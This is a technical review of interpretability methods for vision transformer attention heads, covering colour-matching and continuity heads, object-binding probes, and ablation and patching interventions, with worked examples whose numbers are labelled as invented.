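People notice a single red dot among green ones almost at once. Mehrani and Tsotsos used this effect to test whether attention modules resemble human visual attention. They took 2,514 synthetic images from an existing dataset, P3, each with figures on a 7 by 7 grid and one target that differed in colour, orientation or size. They averaged the module's output over its channels to get one map per layer, then checked whether the target was at the map's highest point. If it wasn't, they covered that point with a circular mask and checked the next highest, repeating this until they found the target or reached the maximum number of attempts.

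For the base ViT, the researchers gave chance levels of 6, 10, 20 and 40 per cent for 15, 25, 50 and 100 attempts. These match the share of the image that the masks cover, since each mask is a circle 16 pixels across with an area of about 201 pixels, or 0.4 per cent of a 224-pixel square image. The true chance level would be higher if the target covered more than one patch. If it covered two, 15 random choices among 196 patches would hit it about 15 per cent of the time.

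The maps did badly even against the lower levels. Detection was below chance in most layers of the base ViT and was best in the early layers. Colour targets were the easiest to find, while results for orientation and size were mostly around chance. Maps from the features after the attention step did better than maps from the attention module. The pattern was similar in the other networks.

The results on photographs were no better. The researchers used 2,001 photographs from the O3 dataset, each showing a group of similar objects with one odd one out. They divided the highest value on the odd object by the highest value on the others, so a ratio above 1 would mean that the odd object stood out. The ratio was below 1 in every layer of every network, except some late layers of two BEiT models. The best earlier model built to predict what stands out had reached 1.4.

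This is a serious problem for the idea that ViT attention works like human attention, but it doesn't count against colour heads, because a head that matches colours should fail this test. For example, an image might have 48 green shapes and one red one, each on a single patch. If the head's score is 2 higher for patches of the same colour, and we ignore the background, the red shape receives a total weight of about 0.27 from all 49 shapes, including itself, while each green shape receives about 1.02. This is because the green shapes match each other and the red one matches only itself. A head that attends to red from everywhere would pass with this image but fail if the odd shape were green, and averaging it with all the other heads could hide both results.

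In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) used the same O3 photographs but computed attention weights separately for each head. For one patch on the target and one on another object, they added up the attention to the same kind of object, to the other kind and to the background. Across 16 models, most of the attention in early layers went to the same kind of object, and the share going to other objects and the background usually grew with depth. SimMIM, a model trained to fill in hidden pixels, showed the opposite trend until they trained it further on classification.

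These measurements are made for each head, but the published curves average them by layer. The objects compared can also match in colour, texture and form at the same time. The measurements support the idea that early layers match by similarity, which makes those layers the first place to look for colour matching, but they do not show that any head uses colour.

### Colour in whole models

Later studies have tested colour more directly but mostly measured the whole model. Bahador (2025), in *Vision Transformers Exhibit Human-Like Biases*, fine-tuned a ViT-Base to predict the properties of a line drawn on a black background. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, trains small additional matrices in the attention layers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The study used four sets of 50,000 images. The first varied only the angle and position of a white line, and the next three added variation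 in length, then width, then colour. All four included different levels of noise.

In the coloured set, the mean error in the predicted angle was 38.1 degrees for blue lines, 37.4 for purple and 35.3 for green, compared with 28.9 for white, 27.3 for pink and 27.0 for orange. Bahador sorted the colours into four groups by their errors, and similar colours, such as blue and purple or green and teal, tended to be in the same group. Bahador took this as evidence that ViTs, like people, divide colours into categories.

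Contrast may explain much of the same pattern. Blue is closer in brightness to the black background than white or yellow is, so the same amount of noise hides a blue line more easily. With the usual RGB values, every colour in the group with the smallest errors has at least two strong channels, while pure blue and pure green have only one. Drawing each colour at several brightness levels would separate the effect of contrast from that of hue.

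The means also depend heavily on a minority of large errors, since the median error for blue was only 7.2 degrees. A line at 10 degrees looks the same as a line at 190 degrees drawn from its other end, but the two were labelled as different angles in the training data. Confusing the ends produces a 180-degree error even when the model has located the line correctly.

Bahador also reports that angle errors were smallest at 180 degrees, and compares this with people's greater sensitivity to horizontal lines. But 0 degrees is horizontal too, and 180 degrees is the middle of the angle scale used in training. A model that predicts angles near the middle of the scale when it is uncertain would make its smallest errors there, even without greater sensitivity to horizontal lines.

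The study's only result about individual heads concerns edges. Bahador identified heads 4, 5 and 12 in layer II as edge detectors because their attention followed the lines and had looked similar in an earlier task. Bahador's example uses white lines on black, where a head that attends to bright patches would look much the same. The colour results come from the model's final predictions, so they are not evidence that any particular head is selective for colour.

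Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared colour in eleven vision encoders with human colour naming, as modelled by COLIBRI. COLIBRI was fitted to a survey of 2,496 people and has 86 colour categories; a colour can belong partly to several of them. Igali and Shamoi used 330 standard colour samples, each drawn as a flat image of a single colour and as a shaded sphere. They measured the difference between every pair of samples in each encoder and in COLIBRI, then calculated the rank correlation between the encoder's differences and COLIBRI's.

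A high correlation could simply mean that the encoder places physically similar colours close together. The researchers therefore also calculated a partial correlation, which removes what ordinary colour distance can explain:

p = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the encoder and COLIBRI, r₂ the correlation between the encoder and ordinary colour distance, and r₃ the correlation between COLIBRI and ordinary colour distance. With invented values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the partial correlation is 0.18/0.57, or about 0.32. Five of the eleven encoders give an idea of the range:

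| Encoder | Correlation, flat | Correlation, sphere | Partial, flat | Partial, sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE ViT-L/16 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet-supervised ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The two MAE models agreed best with human colour naming, but the difference between flat images and spheres matters more for testing heads with drawings. CLIP's correlation rose from 0.40 to 0.56 when the same colours appeared on spheres, while MAE's hardly changed. A weak response to a flat red shape in CLIP may therefore be partly due to the shape's flatness, and repeating the test with a shaded version takes little work.

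Igali and Shamoi then used 7,744 small photographs in which people had named the colour of the main object and of the background. They trained one linear probe for each colour. For models trained with language, such as CLIP, the object probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the background probe. The gap was 7 to 11 points for the supervised and DINOv2 models, and at most 2 points for MAE. The researchers suggest that MAE retains surface colour across the whole image, while training with language ties colour more closely to the main object.

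However, they gave the MAE probes the average of all the patch tokens, while the probes for the supervised models got the final class token and those for the language-trained models got the final image vector. An average over patches contains a lot of background because much of a photograph is background. Some of the difference between MAE and the other models may therefore come from how the researchers read out the vectors. Running every model both ways would show whether it does.

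Igali and Shamoi averaged the tokens in every model when they compared layers. Agreement with human colour naming was already present in the early layers of every model, then fell towards the output in all of them except MAE. All their measurements concern the combined result of many heads. Late layers can still contain colour heads, because an average over all tokens can lose colour structure while one head still adds colour to the class token. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled colour heads in layers 21 and 22 of a 24-layer CLIP model.

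### Matching a colour or favouring red

Yeh and colleagues remain the only ones among these researchers who looked for colour in the attention of single heads, and their hue head seems to match colours. The alternative is a head whose patches all attend to red, and the two kinds of head differ in how they compute their scores. Pan and colleagues write the score between two tokens as a sum of terms:

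score = σ₁(x·u₁)(v₁·y) + σ₂(x·u₂)(v₂·y) + …

Here x is the token that supplies the query, y is the token that supplies the key, and each σ is a fixed strength. In each term, u picks out one property of x and v picks out one property of y. Suppose both u and v measure colour, giving +1 for red and −1 for blue. Their product is +1 when the two tokens have the same colour and −1 when they differ, so the term raises the score between patches of the same colour. If v measures colour but x·u is about the same for every token, the term raises the score of red patches whichever patch supplies the query.

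*Rethinking Query-Key Pairwise Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2022) describes an extreme version of the second case, a network with no queries. Its attention weights depend only on the keys, so every patch uses the same set of weights. Many ordinary ViTs contain a milder version, because they add a fixed vector to every query. The dot product of that vector with a given key is the same for all queries, and it can be larger for red patches. Pan and colleagues left these fixed vectors out of their decomposition, so it could miss part of a head's preference for red.

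*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) draws a similar distinction for objects, treating "same object" as a property of a pair of patches rather than of one patch. "Same colour" is also a property of a pair. The paper's probes decode the same-object relation from the patch tokens of DINOv2-Large, so the finding again concerns whole tokens rather than heads.

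### A test with three squares

The test uses three squares, A, B and C, each 32 pixels wide and covering exactly four patches. A is near the top in the middle, and B and C are lower down on the left and right, equally far from A. In a 14 by 14 grid, A can occupy columns 7 and 8 of rows 3 and 4. B and C can then occupy rows 10 and 11, with B in columns 3 and 4 and C in columns 11 and 12. The red and blue have the same luminance.

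In the first picture, A and B are red and C is blue. If A's patches attend more to B than to C, the head may be responding to matching colours or to red itself. In the second picture, A and B are blue and C is red. If the head responds to matching colours, A's patches will still attend more to B, but if it responds to red, they will attend more to C.

A head that always attends to the lower left would also favour B in both pictures. Two more pictures deal with this by exchanging the colours of B and C. The weights in the following table are invented. Each pair gives the average weight that A's patches give to a patch of B and to a patch of C:

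| Picture | A, B, C | Matches colour | Favours red | Favours lower left | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red, red, blue | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.060, 0.010 |
| 2 | blue, blue, red | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.030, 0.020 |
| 3 | red, blue, red | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.010, 0.050 |
| 4 | blue, red, blue | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.04, 0.01 | 0.020, 0.025 |

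The first three heads are easy to tell apart by eye, but a real head is more likely to resemble the last one. To separate its preferences, the researcher divides B's weight by C's in each picture and takes the natural logarithm, which gives L₁ to L₄. Three combinations then measure the three effects:

matching = (L₁ + L₂ − L₃ − L₄) / 4

red = (L₁ − L₂ − L₃ + L₄) / 4

position = (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄) / 4

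For the mixed head, the logarithms are 1.79, 0.41, −1.61 and −0.22. The effect of matching is 1.01, that of red is 0.69 and that of position is 0.09. Converting these back from logarithms shows that having the same colour multiplies a patch's weight by about 2.7, being red doubles it, and being on the left instead of the right raises it by about 10 per cent. With only the first picture, these three effects would have looked like a single sixfold preference.

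These ratios exclude attention within A, so a head can't pass just because its patches attend mainly to themselves. Lepori and colleagues counted attention from an object to the background as well as to other objects, because models often move information about objects to background tokens. The same could happen here in later layers. It is therefore also worth recording what share of A's attention reaches B and C, because a large ratio between two tiny weights may have little effect.

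In the last two of the six pictures, A is the odd one out. Because B and C have the same colour, neither matching nor a preference for red can make A's patches attend more to one than to the other, so any difference between the weights on B and C must come from position or from the patches' surroundings. With all six pictures, the test can also be repeated with B and C as the source of attention, since the three squares are almost equally far apart.

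The researcher repeats the set with the squares in other places, at other sizes and in other pairs of colours, and compares the three effects with those in untrained networks. Some pairs should be close in hue, because a head that matches red with red and blue with blue may still fail to distinguish red from orange. The hue head that Yeh and colleagues found should show a matching effect well above zero and a red effect near zero. The researcher could then move the squares further apart to test how much of the matching depends on distance, which the gradients could not separate from colour.

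## Testing a head for continuous outlines, and checking it on photographs

Two red patches match in colour wherever they lie in a picture, but two pieces of outline form one line only if they meet at the border between neighbouring patches. Gestalt psychologists, who studied how people group what they see, used the term continuity for the cue that elements on one continuous curve probably belong to the same object. Tartaglini and Lepori searched seven pretrained ViTs for attention heads that respond to this cue. Their study is the fullest example of the procedure so far, with drawn stimuli and a matching control, tests on photographs, and the removal of the heads they found.

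### One patch out of line

Each test image contained one blob on a plain background. The drawing program placed points around a centre at random distances from it, joined them with a smooth curve and filled in the shape. The blob was one of 11 colours and the background was one of the other ten.

The researchers then picked one patch on the blob's edge and moved it in small steps. At t = 0 the patch lined up with its neighbours and the outline was continuous. As t moved away from 0 in either direction, the patch shifted further out of line and the outline broke at its borders. At each step they recorded the largest attention weight from any neighbouring outline patch to the moved patch. They repeated this for every patch along the edge and averaged the results.

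A high weight at t = 0 could come from a head that attends to any neighbour, or to any patch containing an edge. Tartaglini and Lepori therefore made a second version of each image, with the moved patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees. The rotated patch has the same pixels and is in the same position, but its piece of outline no longer joins the pieces on either side. They did not rotate it by 180 degrees, presumably because a straight edge through the middle of a patch would still line up afterwards, with blob and background swapped.

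The head's continuity sensitivity index compares the two versions:

S(t) = weight on the unrotated patch / weight on the rotated patch

If the ratio is below 1, the index counts as 1. The weights in this example are invented:

| Displacement | Weight, unrotated | Weight, rotated | Ratio | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 pixels | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| −4 pixels | 0.040 | 0.020 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
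| 0 pixels | 0.120 | 0.020 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| +4 pixels | 0.044 | 0.022 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| +8 pixels | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the head's tuning curve, a kind of graph that neuroscientists use for single nerve cells. If the head responds to continuity, the curve should peak at zero and fall to about 1 on both sides, because a large displacement breaks the outline whether or not the patch is rotated. The highest-scoring heads in the study had bell-shaped curves like this, and the lowest-scoring heads did not.

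The floor of 1 makes the curves easier to read, but it hides heads that attend more to broken outlines. A head that gives a broken outline four times the weight of an unbroken one has a ratio of 0.25, but gets the same score as a head that ignores outlines. The floor can also turn noise into a score above 1. If a head's ratio is 0.5 on half of the images and 1.5 on the other half, the average is 1, but applying the floor to each image first raises it to 1.25. It is unclear from the published description whether the floor was applied before or after averaging.

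### What the rotated patch rules out

Rotating the patch doesn't change its colours, brightness, amount of edge or distance from its neighbours, so none of these can explain a high index. But a head that matches edge directions would also have an index above 1 at t = 0, even if it ignored whether the edges meet, because neighbouring pieces of a smooth outline run in nearly the same direction and a quarter turn changes the direction of one of them. Moving the patch sideways doesn't change the direction of its edge, so this head would have a raised, flat tuning curve instead of a peak.

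It is harder to rule out that the head responds to colour along the patch border. When the outline is unbroken, the colours on the two sides of the border match. After the rotation, some of the blob's colour lies against the background. A head that compares colours across the border would therefore have the same peak without following a line. One could test this with thin lines that have a short gap at every patch border, so that both sides of the border are always background. A head that follows the line should still prefer the aligned patch.

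In later layers, the two versions of an image can also differ in the neighbours' tokens, because earlier heads have passed information between patches. A head in layer 4 could have a high index only because a head in layer 1 responds to the break. The index would still correctly describe the layer 4 head's attention, but the layer 1 head would be detecting the outline.

A ratio also doesn't show how large the two weights are. A head with weights of 0.16 and 0.02 has an index of 8, and so does a head with weights of 0.0008 and 0.0001, which are both far below the even share of about 0.005. If the rotated weight rises by 0.0001 in each head, the first head's index barely changes, to 7.96, but the second head's falls to 4.

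*Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, explains that a ratio's limits become infinite when the denominator does not differ significantly from zero. Simulations in *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) show that a common approximation, the delta method, can give intervals that miss the true ratio too often when the denominator's mean is close to zero. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, but a tiny weight in the denominator that varies from image to image causes much the same problem.

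The index also depends on whether the weights are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose a head gives one edge patch a weight of 0.10 in both versions, and another edge patch 0.0008 in the unrotated version and 0.00005 in the rotated one. Dividing first gives ratios of 1 and 16, which average 8.5, while averaging the weights first gives a ratio of about 1.01. Tartaglini and Lepori's description suggests that they averaged first, which is safer. Anyone who repeats the test should still report the weights beside the index, and could require a minimum weight, such as the even share, before calling anything a continuity head.

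### Where the heads are

Most of the heads with a high index were in the first four layers, numbered 0 to 3. In the two ImageNet-supervised models they were mainly in layers 1 and 2, and DINO had the most in layer 2. In CLIP with 16-pixel patches they were before layer 4, while DINOv2 and MAE had some as late as layers 4 and 5. CLIP with 32-pixel patches had a few in later layers.

Tartaglini and Lepori also scored two untrained networks with the same architecture as the supervised models. Every head outside layer 0 scored 1. They suggest that the first layer works with something close to raw pixels, so even random weights can treat the two versions differently. A high score in layer 0 of a trained model should therefore be compared with the scores in layer 0 of an untrained one. In later layers, an untrained network is an easy baseline to beat because its attention is nearly even, so noise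 barely changes the ratio. The index of a trained head with sharp attention may be noisy.

The heads' early position fits the task, since comparing a token with its neighbour takes little more than the pixels in each patch. It is also a reason not to expect too much of these heads. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025), 50 people and more than 1,000 models had to recognise objects whose outlines had been broken into fragments. People did well with few fragments, but most of the models were barely better than guessing. Only those trained on the largest datasets, with around 5 billion examples, came close to human performance. A model can have a head that links two neighbouring pieces of an outline and still fail to put the whole outline together.

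### From outlines to objects

Tartaglini and Lepori wanted to know whether continuity helps a model work out which patches belong to one object, a task known as object binding. They built on *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, whose researchers trained a probe to tell from two patch tokens whether both lie on the same object. The probe computes

p = σ(xᵀWy + b)

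where x and y are the two tokens, W is a learned symmetric matrix, b is a learned number and σ turns the result into a probability. Because the probe multiplies the tokens together, it can detect that they match. A linear probe, which only adds up a score for each token, did clearly worse from the middle layers on. An attention score has the same product form, so a head could in principle use this information.

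On photographs from the ADE20K dataset, always answering "different objects" would be right for 72.6 per cent of pairs. The probe reached 90.2 per cent for DINOv2-Large, 84.2 for a supervised ViT-L, 82.9 for CLIP and 76.3 for MAE. In a picture of identical red cars, DINOv2 distinguished the cars in its middle layers but increasingly merged them towards the output. The researchers also took the part of each token that the probe uses and shuffled it between patches. Afterwards, a measure of how well the model's tokens could be used to outline single objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent.

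For the drawn version, Tartaglini and Lepori put two identical copies of a blob in each image, so that colour, texture and overall form could not separate them. They trained the probe on the intact images and then also tested it on two kinds of scrambled image. In one, they rotated each patch of the object on the spot. In the other, they shuffled the patches among the places that the object occupied. The scrambled column gives the better of the two results, and guessing would be right about half the time:

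| Model | Blobs, intact | Blobs, scrambled | Curves, intact | Curves, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 98.7% | 87.2% | 97.3% | 80.7% |
| MAE | 99.0% | 87.3% | 95.3% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet-supervised, 16-pixel patches | 95.5% | 84.7% | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 91.3% | 81.3% | 89.9% | 80.5% |
| DINO | 91.2% | 85.1% | 86.9% | 76.3% |

The curves are open lines 6 pixels thick. Scrambling lowered accuracy for every model on both kinds of drawing, which supports a role for continuity. But on the blobs, DINOv2 kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing, so much of that advantage must come from other cues, such as closeness. The drop in accuracy may also overstate the role of continuity, because the probe was not trained on scrambled images and their unfamiliarity alone could lower its accuracy. Training a second probe on scrambled images would show the size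 of this effect.

MAE had the best result on drawn blobs and the worst on photographs, so a probe's success on drawn shapes is a poor guide to its success on photographs. The two studies used different sizes of MAE, which may account for part of the gap. Another possible reason is that MAE follows edges and plain areas well but does not connect the differently coloured parts of a real object.

These probes also concern only patches. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, point out that a model may represent which patches belong together without representing which features do, for example that the circle is blue and the square is red. They found that the class token held less than half of this information about features, while the patch tokens together held nearly all of it.

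### Removing the continuity heads

If continuity heads help with binding, removing them should lower the probe's accuracy, and more so on intact shapes than on scrambled ones. For each layer, Tartaglini and Lepori mean-ablated the five heads with the highest index up to that layer and measured how much accuracy fell on each kind of image. They called the difference between the two drops selectivity. They then repeated the ablation with 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads in every layer as the real set. This matching matters because removing any five early heads may lower accuracy more than removing five late ones.

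The continuity heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer per model. Tartaglini and Lepori call these results "positive, but somewhat preliminary". Their main reservation is that the choice of five heads is arbitrary. Many of the models have far more than five plausible continuity heads, so some of the random sets must contain a few. If half of the 12 heads in a layer respond to continuity, a random choice of two includes at least one of them 77 per cent of the time. This makes a difference between the continuity heads and the random sets harder to detect, so the true effect could be larger than it appears.

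Other features of the design make an advantage easier to find by chance. The researchers compared the real set with the middle half of the random sets, and a set with no special role would lie above that range one time in four. If the 12 layers were independent, this would happen in at least one of them about 97 per cent of the time. The real figure is lower because many of the same heads are ablated for several layers, but an advantage in one layer per model is still weak evidence. A stronger test would choose the layer on the blob images and then measure selectivity in that layer on the curves.

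Selectivity can also arise without any special link to continuity. On intact blobs DINOv2's probe is 48.6 points above guessing, and on scrambled ones 37.1. An ablation that removes a fifth of each advantage costs 9.7 points in the first case and 7.4 in the second, a selectivity of 2.3. Heads that do more general damage would thus look more selective. Comparing the share of the advantage lost, instead of the points lost, would remove this effect. (Swapping a head's output between two images is a more precise intervention than mean ablation.)

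### How far apart to draw the shapes

The probes depend on distance, and this affects how the drawings should look. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained the same kind of probe on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and sorted pairs of patches from the same object by how far apart they were. For objects covering 32 to 64 patches, the average probability that the probe gave to "same object" was 0.74 for pairs up to 3 patches apart, 0.60 at 6 to 10 patches and 0.54 beyond 22. The curves for smaller and larger objects were almost the same. Singal describes the decline as

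P = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

Here d is the distance in patches, λ is the distance over which the first term shrinks to 37 per cent of its value, and c is a floor that does not depend on distance. On photographs from COCO, a large collection with marked objects, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and 7.6 for CLIP, and c was a little over 0.4 for both. MAE showed hardly any binding signal.

Singal notes that some decline is expected, because nearby patches tend to have similar features anyway. The floor seems to reflect the class of the object. The probe failed to separate two objects about 12 to 13 points more often when they were of the same class than when they were of different classes. For drawings, this suggests that two identical circles are a harder test than a circle and a square, and that results from the two tests should not be averaged together.

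The same decline with distance affects comparisons of large and small shapes. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 per cent for those of 64 or more, mostly because the patches in larger objects were farther apart. A researcher who finds that a model "binds" small circles better than big ones should therefore repeat the comparison with pairs of patches that are equally far apart.

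When a picture contains two shapes, the distance between two patches can indicate whether they belong to the same shape, because patches of one shape are usually closer together than patches of different shapes. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) measured this in photographs with two objects of the same category. Closeness alone had an AUC of 0.79, where the AUC is the probability that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, and 0.5 is chance. When the researchers used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs at every offset (distance and direction), the AUC of closeness fell to chance.

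The same can be done with drawings. Suppose two bars lie in one row of patches, the first on patches 1 to 4 and the second on patches 6 to 9. Pairs within a bar are 1.7 patches apart on average, and pairs between bars are 5 apart. But at an offset of three patches, two pairs lie within the bars (1 and 4, 6 and 9) and two lie between them (3 and 6, 4 and 7). A head can't pass a test restricted to these four pairs by favouring close patches. If the bars were ten patches apart, no pair between them would have the same offset as a pair within one.

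This is why Tartaglini and Lepori kept the gap between their two blobs to between 5 and 12 pixels, less than the width of one patch. The small gap reduces the help from closeness but does not remove it, since pairs within a blob are still closer on average. Closeness probably accounts for some of the 87.2 per cent on scrambled blobs. The continuity index avoids this problem because it compares the same neighbours at the same distance in both versions. Singal measured the decline only on photographs, so the range may differ for plain shapes on a 14 by 14 grid.

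### From drawings to photographs

To see whether the same heads respond to outlines in other images, Tartaglini and Lepori repeated the measurement on the open curves and on ImageNet photographs with marked object outlines. On the photographs they measured the index only at t = 0, because moving a patch of a photograph also creates a break in the background. Of the two rotations, they used the one that drew more attention from the neighbours, which makes the denominator larger and the test stricter.

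Each model now had three lists of 144 scores, and the researchers correlated every pair of lists. The correlations averaged 0.664 across models and pairs, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The reported p-values range from 5 × 10⁻⁴ down to about 10⁻⁴², which for 144 heads corresponds to correlations from roughly 0.29 to 0.86. The agreement is well beyond chance but varies a lot.

To see what an average correlation of 0.664 means, suppose four heads score 5 on drawings, four score 5 on photographs, and the rest score 1 in each case. If three heads are in both groups of four, the correlation is 0.74, and if only two are, it is 0.49. The average lies between these, so someone who picks the best few heads from drawings can expect many of them to respond to outlines in photographs too, though any one of them may not.

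The average also includes one pair, blobs and curves, in which both sets of images are drawings. Only the other two pairs compare drawings with photographs. If blobs and curves agreed at 0.8, those two pairs would have to average about 0.6. Anyone who wants to rely on drawings needs the average for the pairs with photographs.

Depth could account for some of the agreement. If early heads score above 1 on all three sets and late heads do not, the lists will correlate even if the ranking within each layer is random. *Objects as Addresses* reports such a case for two other properties of DINOv2's heads, which correlated at 0.38 across all 144 heads but only 0.06 within layers. The same within-layer calculation would be easy to do for the continuity index.

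Noise, by contrast, lowers a correlation. If repeating the test on new images of the same kind gave a correlation of only 0.8 for both drawings and photographs, even a perfect match between the two would show a correlation of at most 0.8, and an observed 0.664 would point to a true value of about 0.83. Splitting each image set in half and correlating the head scores from the two halves would provide this ceiling. *Objects as Addresses* reports rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.98 between head scores on two sets of photographs. Those scores measured how well a head separates two objects of the same category, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show that head scores can be very stable across sets of photographs.

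Results on photographs also depend on the choice of test. With a broad test that included background patches and objects of different categories, the best component in DINOv2 was the keys of a head in layer 11, which responded to both buses in an example picture. After the researchers matched category and offset, the best component was the attention of a head in layer 10, which responded to only one bus. In another head, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 once offsets were equal. A photograph test without these controls can therefore confirm the wrong head, and when its results disagree with those from the drawings, the photograph test may be the one that is wrong.

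The same paper found that MAE's best head separated objects on COCO with an AUC of 0.765, as high as the best head in any of the eight models, although probes on MAE's tokens do badly. The strongest heads in DINOv2, DINOv3 and MAE were in the last layers, far from the continuity heads. Early heads may supply information about outlines that later heads use to separate objects, but neither study tested this.

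Differences between a head's scores on drawings and photographs can also be informative. A head with a high index on blobs and a low one on photographs may need flat colours or a sharp edge, while one with the opposite pattern may respond to texture. Rotating a patch of a photograph disturbs grass, fur or brickwork as well as the outline, so a head that responds to any such seam would score high even if it were insensitive to objects. Rotating textured patches far from any outline would reveal such a head. Cutting out a real object and pasting it on a new background is a useful step between drawings and photographs. *Objects as Addresses* did this with two identical copies of a zebra. Moving one copy shifted the average position that its patches attended to in DINOv2 by 4.7 patches, compared with 1.0 for the copy that stayed put.

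### What else the head does

A correlation of 0.664 might seem to conflict with a finding about language models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presented a tool for examining heads on a wide range of text and used it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The paper concluded that a head's behaviour on the full range of data "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

One of their heads was known to help work out the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text it also linked the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words that the model had split. A second head was known to help choose answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active contained such a question. It seemed to have the more general role of finding content that the model is about to repeat.

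The third case is closest to a test with drawn shapes. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on real text. Some of the head's strongest examples did not involve places, and others involved places from a single region with no odd one out. The researchers believe they isolated a real but incomplete part of what the head does.

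The two findings are compatible because they answer different questions. Tartaglini and Lepori replaced the drawings with photographs, but they still only compared attention between neighbouring outline patches with and without a rotation. Their result shows that a head's response to outlines carries over to photographs, but leaves open whether the head attends mostly to outlines or to something that no blob contains. A head could have an index of 8 on both kinds of image and still attend mainly to text or faces. Mehrani and Tsotsos's odd-one-out maps failed on both drawings and photographs, and that agreement is limited in the same way.

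The evidence from HeadVis is limited, since it comes from a few heads that the researchers chose in language models, and "rarely" is their impression rather than a count. But the method is easy to apply to vision transformers. A researcher could run a continuity head on several thousand varied photographs, without choosing the patches in advance, and collect the pairs of patches between which it passes the most information, measured by weight and by the length of the vector. They could then count how many of those pairs are neighbours on one outline, and compare that share with the share for other heads in the same layer. "Continuity head" would be a fair name if the head's share were 80 per cent, but a misleading one if it were 15 per cent and the other pairs had nothing to do with outlines, even though the head does respond to outlines.

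## Changing a head or its input to test cause

A head can respond to red circles in every drawing and photograph and still make no difference to the model's answer. Later layers may not use the colour information in its output, or they may get the same information from other heads. Measuring the head's output more carefully can't show whether the model uses it. To find out, a researcher has to change the output and see whether the answer changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how this problem led researchers from visualising heads to intervening on them.

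Changing the image is also an intervention, but it only tests what causes the head's response. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) gives an example from ViTs with a penalty on passing information between patches. When the penalty was high, only one of 36 heads stayed active. Repeating a patch within the image made this head's output steadily more negative, so repetition causes the response. Testing whether the rest of the model needs that response requires changing the head while keeping the image the same.

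### Three ways to change a head

Suppose a researcher has two drawings for CLIP, a red circle and a blue circle of equal luminance in the same place on the same grey. The red score of a picture is its similarity to the text "a red circle" minus its similarity to "a blue circle". The scores in this table are invented:

| What happens to the head's output | Red picture | Blue picture | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
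| Nothing | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| Replaced by its average | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Difference from the average doubled | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Copied from the other picture | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.06 |

For mean ablation, the researcher replaces the head's output at each token with its average at that token over the whole balanced set of drawings, using the same averages for both pictures. Here the gap between the two scores shrinks by a fifth, so the part of the output that varies between pictures was helping to separate red from blue. The gap matters more than either score because, if both scores had fallen by 0.01, the ablation would have pushed both pictures towards "blue" and the head would have had no effect on telling the colours apart.

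Removing a head cannot show what it contributed, because removal takes away everything the head passes on, including anything about position or form. The test therefore needs a comparison task, such as telling circles from squares. Replacing the head's output with its average over photographs would also remove whatever the head normally adds for a plain drawing, which could hurt performance on both tasks.

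Scaling multiplies the head's output by a number α. A value of 1 leaves the output unchanged, 0 deletes it, and a negative value reverses it. Plain multiplication also changes the part of the output that is the same for every picture, so scaling only the difference from the average is cleaner. If the head acts on the answer directly, the gap in the example is 0.08 + 0.02α, which grows steadily with α. A steady change over many values is better evidence than a change at one. Closing the gap would take α = −4, which produces a signal far outside the range that pictures produce. A reversed answer at that setting would be weak evidence of what the head normally does.

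The choice of measure can also affect which heads are picked out. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) ranked heads by how much accuracy changed as α varied, and separately by whether some value of α raised accuracy above the unchanged model's. The two rankings did not fully agree.

Copying takes two runs:

1. The model processes the blue picture, and the researcher stores the head's output at every token.
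2. The model processes the red picture, but with the stored output in place of the head's own.
3. The researcher records the red score, then repeats the procedure in the other direction.

In the example, the red score drops from 0.06 to 0.04, a fifth of the way to the blue picture's −0.04. Because the pictures differ only in colour, the colour difference in this head's output must be enough to change the score. Copying from a second red picture with slightly different pixel noise serves as a control, and should change almost nothing. The circles have to be in the same place in both pictures, or the copied output for the circle would end up on background tokens.

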